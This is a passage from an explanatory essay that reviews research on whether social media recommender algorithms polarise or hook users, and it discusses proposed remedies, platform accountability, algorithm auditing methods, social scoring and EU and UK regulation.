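Burr and colleagues were more cautious about polarisation, and the studies they cited had mixed results. Eytan Bakshy and colleagues, working with Facebook, found that its ranking slightly reduced the political content people saw from the other side, but that their choice of friends mattered more. Seth Flaxman and colleagues examined the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans. Articles people reached through social media or search were more ideologically segregated than those they found by visiting news sites directly, but these channels also exposed them to more opposing views. Levi Boxell and colleagues found that polarisation had grown most among the Americans least likely to use the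 internet, and more among people over 75 than among those aged 18 to 39.

The claim that YouTube leads viewers down "rabbit holes" has also weakened. Milli and colleagues cite later research that found viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, so many may have been looking for that material.

Experiments that change people's feeds are more informative than browsing histories. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran several on consenting users. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users a chronological feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their polarisation did not change measurably. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues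 cut the content people saw from like-minded sources by about a third, which also had no measurable effect on attitudes (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) raised a serious objection to the Facebook comparison in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced the spread of untrustworthy news, so the ordinary feed in the experiment probably showed less of it than usual. This matters more for misinformation than for polarisation, but it means the results describe one unusual version of the algorithm.

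*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment on X, which the researchers ran without the company's cooperation. Their browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Showing people less content hostile to the other party or to democratic norms made them about two points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale, and showing them more made them cooler by a similar amount. This is good evidence that ranking can affect how people feel about opponents, though it doesn't show how long the change lasts.

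For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted towards conservative positions, for example on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Switching feeds in the opposite direction had no comparable effect. Hostility between the parties did not change significantly in either case.

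This asymmetry probably arose because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off. That may also help explain the null results at Meta, where people who lost the algorithm kept the friends and pages it had helped them collect over the years. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to the lasting change in belief that Burr and colleagues described. But the users moved in one political direction instead of towards opposite extremes, and the researchers did not track them for years.

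### Does use become compulsive?

In 2018, Burr and colleagues judged the evidence on addiction insufficient. One study they considered reported signs of addiction to Facebook, but it used criteria adapted from those for substance dependence and tested only college students. Two reviews had found the evidence inconclusive.

Economists have since studied a narrower question, whether people use their phones more than they would like. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tracked about 2,000 American adults. They paid some participants to cut their use of social media and web browsers for three weeks. Use fell by almost an hour a day and was still down by 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, which suggests that the apps form habits. Other participants received a tool for setting their own daily limits, without being paid to use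 their phones less. They cut their use by about 22 minutes a day, though people without self-control problems would have had little reason to set limits. From a model fitted to these results, the economists estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

This is much stronger evidence than the Moment figures for Cristianini's suspicion that time spent overstates what people want. But overuse is not the same as addiction, and estimates of addiction depend heavily on how strictly researchers define it. *Prevalence of social media addiction across 32 nations* (Cecilia Cheng and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies and got figures from 5% under strict criteria to 25% under lenient ones. *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, 2025) found that 18% of a sample of adult Instagram users thought they were at least somewhat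 addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction.

Giving up social media also doesn't reliably make people feel better. In *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction*, Laura Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) combined ten abstinence studies and found no significant benefit on average.

None of this evidence isolates the recommender's effect, since notifications, messages from friends and boredom also keep people on their phones. Guess and colleagues showed that people spend less time on a feed without personalised ranking, but the ranking could keep people longer either by exploiting a weakness or by making the feed better. Nobody has yet shown that a recommender's learning changes what users want, rather than how often they give in to temptation.

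### What short experiments can miss

Small changes may add up over years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed moves someone's opinion by a tenth of a point each week on a 100-point scale. If the shifts last, they add up to 0.7 points after seven weeks and 26 after five years. If half of the accumulated shift wears off every week, the total never exceeds 0.2 points. A seven-week experiment that can detect only changes of two points or more would miss both the alarming first case and the trivial second one.

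Experiments on individuals can also miss effects that reach people through everyone else's behaviour. When researchers give one person a chronological feed, that person's friends, newspapers and politicians still write for an audience that engagement ranking has selected. If ranking rewards angry posts and people therefore write more of them, both groups in the experiment read the angrier posts, so comparing the groups does not reveal the effect. The same problem weakens Boxell's comparison of age groups, because a 75-year-old who never goes online may watch television programmes about what people said there. It matters especially for Cristianini's argument that the agent is the whole platform together with its users, because changing the feeds of a few thousand people leaves most of that agent unchanged.

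But a slow loop or no loop at all could have produced these null results. The limits of the experiments are a reason to be less confident that feeds are harmless, but they are not evidence that feeds are harmful. So far, researchers have observed parts of a loop at most. On X, the algorithm showed people activists and people followed them. Nobody has measured whether those new follows then led the algorithm to offer something more extreme, or whether people followed that too.

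## What does he propose, and would it work?

In 2018 Burr and colleagues expected remedies to come from new technology, new business models, new laws and possibly education. Most of their own suggestions were changes to the recommender itself. Cristianini has since placed more emphasis on inspection and law.

### Slowing the loop

Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. Some online services already have it. Once a search engine answers a question, the user has no reason to keep searching and leaves. A feed seldom satisfies people like this, so Burr and colleagues suggest adding negative feedback. A recommender could occasionally show people opinions they don't usually see. For people at risk of compulsive use, it could offer smaller rewards or limit consumption.

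In the earlier example of item B, each click added a point to the next round's click rate. Suppose that the habit also fades by two points a round. At a click rate of 30%, ten offers bring three clicks and the rate rises to 31%. If a limit reduces the offers to five, they bring 1.5 clicks and the rate falls to 29.5%. A limit can therefore turn growth into decline, but only if the habit fades by itself. If it doesn't, the limit only slows the growth.

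Experiments support limits on use more than variety in content. People who could set their own daily limits cut their phone use, but reducing like-minded content on Facebook did not measurably change attitudes. Reordered feeds on X made people warmer towards the other party by showing them fewer hostile posts.

Burr and colleagues raise most of the objections themselves. They ask whether a company that promotes a healthier diet of news over clickbait would be coercing its users. The cap on B has the same difficulty, since a rising click rate may reflect a compulsion or a new interest, and someone has to decide which to limit. Limits that users set for themselves largely avoid this, but they help only people who recognise that they have a problem.

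Some users would not welcome more variety either. Members of minority groups may value a closed space where they can discuss their identity without fear of criticism. There is also some evidence that contrary information can strengthen the belief it challenges (the backfire effect), but Burr and colleagues describe its extent as contentious. One of the studies they cite, by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, tested corrections on 52 issues and found no backfire, so this is probably the weakest objection. The objection about lost revenue is harder to answer, because a company that earns its money from clicks has little reason to make its recommender worse at getting them. Burr and colleagues concede that change may require regulation or a different way of making money.

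They also discuss "nudges to reason", the philosopher Neil Levy's term for prompts like the pause before sharing an emotional news story. Such a prompt leaves the decision with the user, whereas a default works best when the user makes no decision. One critic they cite, Geoff Keeling, still thinks these prompts fail to treat people as capable of reasoning for themselves. That seems harsh, since anyone can dismiss the prompt. In practice, people would soon ignore a prompt that appeared on everything, so the platform would have to make an editorial judgement about which posts get one.

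### Could a recommender learn what its user values?

Stuart Russell's research group has proposed a deeper change, making the agent uncertain about its goal. In inverse reward design, the agent treats the reward its designers wrote as evidence of what they meant, and relies on it mainly in situations like those they had in mind. In unfamiliar situations, it considers several interpretations of the reward and avoids actions that would turn out badly under some of them.

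Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a news site rewards its recommender for clicks on articles, which readers usually value, and then adds short videos. Readers click 10% of the articles they see and 30% of the videos. An ordinary agent switches to videos. An agent that doubts its reward allows that a click on a video may be worth +1 to the reader, like a click on an article, or −1. If *p* is the probability that it is worth +1, the expected values are:

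- **video:** 0.3 × (2*p* − 1)
- **article:** 0.1

The agent shows videos only if *p* is above two-thirds. A more cautious agent, which judged each option by its worst possible result, would stay with articles unless it was certain.

Burr and colleagues find the proposal interesting but doubt that the agent can learn what it needs to know from behaviour. People decide partly by habit and emotion and partly by slower deliberation, and a click does not show which process produced it. In the example, both interpretations predict that readers will click 30% of the videos, so by Bayes' rule more clicks would not change *p*. The agent's uncertainty would make it careful but would not help it learn what the reader values.

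This is a strong objection to learning from clicks alone. But an agent in doubt, unlike a confident one, has a reason to ask its users, and Milli and colleagues showed that using their answers can produce a noticeably different feed. Asking would not settle every case. In a ride-sharing app, the driver wants a higher fare and the passenger a lower one, and Burr and colleagues conclude that aligning the agent with its user's values would not work there. Even if the agent knew exactly what both parties wanted, it would still not know how to weigh one against the other.

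### Who answers for a platform?

If a platform is a social machine, neither its designers nor its users choose most of what it does. One response is to hold the software itself to account. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that anything that interacts with its environment, changes its own state and adapts its own rules is an agent, and that it is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause good or evil, even if it has no mind. They think people can hold a program accountable, which means that they may censure it by repairing, removing or deleting it. They do not think a program can be responsible, because it lacks the characteristics needed to deserve reward or punishment.

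Burr and colleagues accept that recommenders meet these conditions, but remain neutral on whether that makes them moral agents. They note that many animals would also meet them, although few people regard animals as moral agents, and that moral agency arguably requires moral responsibility. Many philosophers also think a moral agent must be something that others can wrong. At least some animals can plausibly be wronged, but it is much less plausible that current software can be.

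The authors like the distinction because it helps to divide accountability among the organisations behind a system, for instance according to whether they could have foreseen a fault before deployment. They also see that it might lead the public to censure a program and take no action against the company that runs it. That would be a bad result, since the threat of deleting a recommender deters the company but not the recommender itself. A lack of detailed control is also a weak excuse for the company, because it decides whether to run the system, what to reward and when to switch it off. Similarly, the owner of a dangerous dog may have to pay for a bite that the owner never ordered.

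Making this work in court is harder. Kolt (2026) applies the law and economics of agency, which deal with people who act on behalf of others, to AI agents in general, and warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims, but according to an article on AIhub, the EU has withdrawn it.

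### What should inspectors be able to see?

Cristianini wants to regulate these systems rather than switch them off. He told Schiaffonati (2023), in *La scorciatoia*, that going back is impossible because societies have already dismantled part of the older infrastructure and competitors have no reason to give up the technology. In his view it would also be irresponsible, because people benefit from AI in medicine and education and from free services such as translation. He said that licences and inspections "are not a taboo".

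Cristianini begins the last chapter of *The Shortcut*, "Regulating, Not Unplugging", with auditability, which he defines as "being designed in a way that enables some form of inspection". He puts this first because nobody can enforce safety, fairness, privacy or transparency without a way to check for them. In a 2023 article, he asked how anyone could ensure that a machine decides fairly without being able to look inside it. He also asked how anyone could stop a machine from collecting the personal data it depends on, or expect it to keep harmful content from users when its purpose is to learn what they click.

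These statements give reasons for auditing and some idea of what to look for, but they do not specify who would carry out inspections, how often, which records a company would have to open, or what would happen if it failed an inspection.

Cristianini is not especially hopeful about enforcement. In 2023 Italy's privacy authority blocked ChatGPT, objecting that its maker had gathered personal data from the web without a legal basis and that the chatbot gave false information. These objections might have challenged the whole method of building such systems, but the company resolved the case by adding disclaimers and changing its terms. Cristianini thought the case might be a preview of later struggles. He told Schiaffonati that people want to hand difficult work to machines and also to understand how the machines do it. Accepting opaque machines would probably be the easiest course, he said,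 though it would bring some anxiety and loss of autonomy.

He also told AIhub in 2023 that "we should really clarify all the facts" before legal regulation could be effective. This is in tension with the 2018 paper, which held that any technology able to steer behaviour needs careful analysis and regulation, as medicines do. The two positions are compatible if the first rules open platforms to inspection, since regulators would get the facts through inspection.

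Others have worked out methods for inspecting algorithms. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inspecting algorithms in social media platforms* (2020), regulators then had no established way to do this. The institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) describes six methods, and the last column below applies them to Cristianini's worries.

| Method | What inspectors do | What they could learn about a recommender |
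|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the program | The goal its designers set, but not necessarily what it has learned from users |
| User survey | Question users | Whether people regret what they watch, if they answer accurately |
| Scraping audit | Automatically collect what pages display | What the platform offers, but not why |
| API audit | Request data through the platform's own interface | Whatever the company makes available |
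| Sock-puppet audit | Run fake accounts | How recommendations respond to a chosen history of clicks |
| Crowd-sourced audit | Collect data from volunteers | What real people see, if the volunteers are typical |

A fake account can show that an agent responds to clicks on extreme videos by recommending more extreme ones, but not whether a real person would have kept clicking, because the account follows a script and has no preferences of its own. To test for second-order effects, inspectors would have to follow real users over time.

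Auditing from outside is difficult even for simpler questions. Rottembourg, of the French research institute Inria, says the test queries must be representative and cover enough of the system's behaviour to find serious harm, but be few enough not to disrupt the platform. The platform must also be unable to recognise them, or it could behave differently for the auditor. A regulator with legal access to internal records would avoid some of these problems, so the auditor's powers, which Cristianini leaves open, matter at least as much as the principle of auditing.

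### Governing by score

Regulators might also use such systems. In 2013 the publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed that governments learn from Uber, which uses passengers' ratings to remove bad drivers without rules or inspectors from above. Officials would choose a clear outcome, measure it in real time and adjust the rules accordingly. Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On social machines for algorithmic regulation*, asked what would happen if a whole society worked like this. Each citizen would have a score that rose or fell with their behaviour and affected their opportunities, so people would adapt their behaviour to protect their score.

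The Chinese county of Suining tried something close to this. Residents started with 1,000 points and lost 50 for a drunk-driving conviction. Their totals put them in classes from A to D, and class A had preferential access to jobs. The county dropped the classes after criticism in the state media. Cristianini and Scantamburlo point out that China's national plans relied on blacklists rather than a score. They add that no algorithm generated the incentives automatically, so the Chinese system lacked the autonomy that O'Reilly's proposal implied.

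Their working examples come from employment. Uber's software tracked how many rides drivers accepted and cancelled, and used the sensors in their phones to judge how safely they drove. Ratings were meant to protect passengers from bad drivers. On some services, drivers whose average rating fell below 4.6 stars out of five could lose access to the app, so some put up with bad behaviour from passengers who might retaliate with a poor review.

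Any score that stands in for what people care about can have a similar effect. Universities responded to league tables by hiring "ranking managers". If a citizen's score also depended on their friends' scores, people would avoid low scorers, whose prospects would then get worse. Cristianini and Scantamburlo suggest that several scores would be safer than one combined score. Publishing the formula would encourage people to game it, but keeping it secret would prevent them from working out how to act.

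They thought it unlikely that any European country would adopt such a system outright, and worried more that one would take hold gradually. Their example was ORCID, a scheme that gives researchers a number to distinguish them from others of the same name. Many journals now require this number, which links authors to citation counts. As a system of this kind grows, people lose more by staying out, an effect they called "gravitational pull". Because a transfer of power to such a system might be hard to reverse, they wanted public debate before anyone deploys it.

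The paper's stated aim is mainly to raise questions, and its evidence about work comes largely from journalism. Drivers lose something by leaving Uber, but they can leave it more easily than citizens can leave a state, so the workplace is an imperfect guide to how a whole society would behave. This makes the warning more serious, because a badly chosen score would do more harm to people who could not escape it.

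### How far does the law go?

The EU's Digital Services Act now contains much of what Cristianini asked for in general terms. Each year, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks that their design and algorithms create, including risks to mental well-being, children and public debate. They must take steps to reduce these risks and pay for annual independent audits of their compliance. They must also offer a version of each feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and give approved researchers access to data for studying the risks. The European Commission can demand explanations of algorithms, carry out inspections and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

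The Commission has used the Act against the kind of design that Burr and colleagues compared to a slot machine. In 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to stop offering EU users points for watching videos. In February 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding, which TikTok can contest, that the app's endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and highly personalised recommendations breached the Act. It said that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of compulsive use, and suggested real screen-time breaks and changes to the recommender, which are forms of negative feedback. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data.

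Fabbri, in a thesis at the IMT School in Lucca, criticises the Commission's process for checking recommenders as opaque, and proposes a design that would give users more control over short-video feeds. Users have a right to a feed without profiling, but they have to find it and choose it. Switching may also come too late to undo the algorithm's influence. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched the algorithm off kept following the activists it had led them to.

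The EU's AI Act, as Fontanin notes, bans subliminal techniques that undermine people's ability to make informed decisions. The ban also covers purposefully manipulative techniques and the exploitation of weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. It applies to techniques that have either the aim or the effect of seriously distorting behaviour. This comes close to Cristianini's point that nobody need intend the harm, although companies could argue that the word "purposefully" requires intent. The ban applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely, so a feed that gradually gives someone worse taste in videos would almost certainly be lawful.

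The same Act bans social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment or to penalties in an unrelated part of life. This addresses much of Cristianini and Scantamburlo's fear of a general score for citizens, but a driver's rating that affects only driving work would usually fall outside the ban. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, fills part of that gap by requiring human oversight of software that manages platform workers and requiring a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The AI Act's requirements for software that manages workers are among those facing delay. AIhub reports that the EU's "Digital Omnibus" proposal has pushed meaningful enforcement of the Act to 2027–2028.

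Cristianini considered machines that choose their own sub-goals a more serious problem than recommenders. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the AI Act faces significant obstacles in governing such machines because legislators drafted it before these agents were widely used.

British law concentrates on harmful content, especially for children. Cristianini's 2023 article mentions Molly Russell, who died at 14. The coroner partly blamed an algorithm that had shown her harmful material she had not asked for. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, services that children are likely to use must assess how their algorithms and other features might harm children, and keep material that encourages suicide or self-harm out of children's feeds. The regulator, Ofcom, can audit companies and fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The Act does not give adults a general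 right to a feed without profiling. Consumer law helps with some impulsive purchases, but Burr and colleagues noted that its protections for online shoppers had exceptions, such as travel tickets and package holidays.

Both the EU and the UK regulate some harms that might follow when a recommender changes its users. Neither treats a change in what an adult believes or wants as a harm in itself, and a regulator probably couldn't do so without deciding what people should believe and want.
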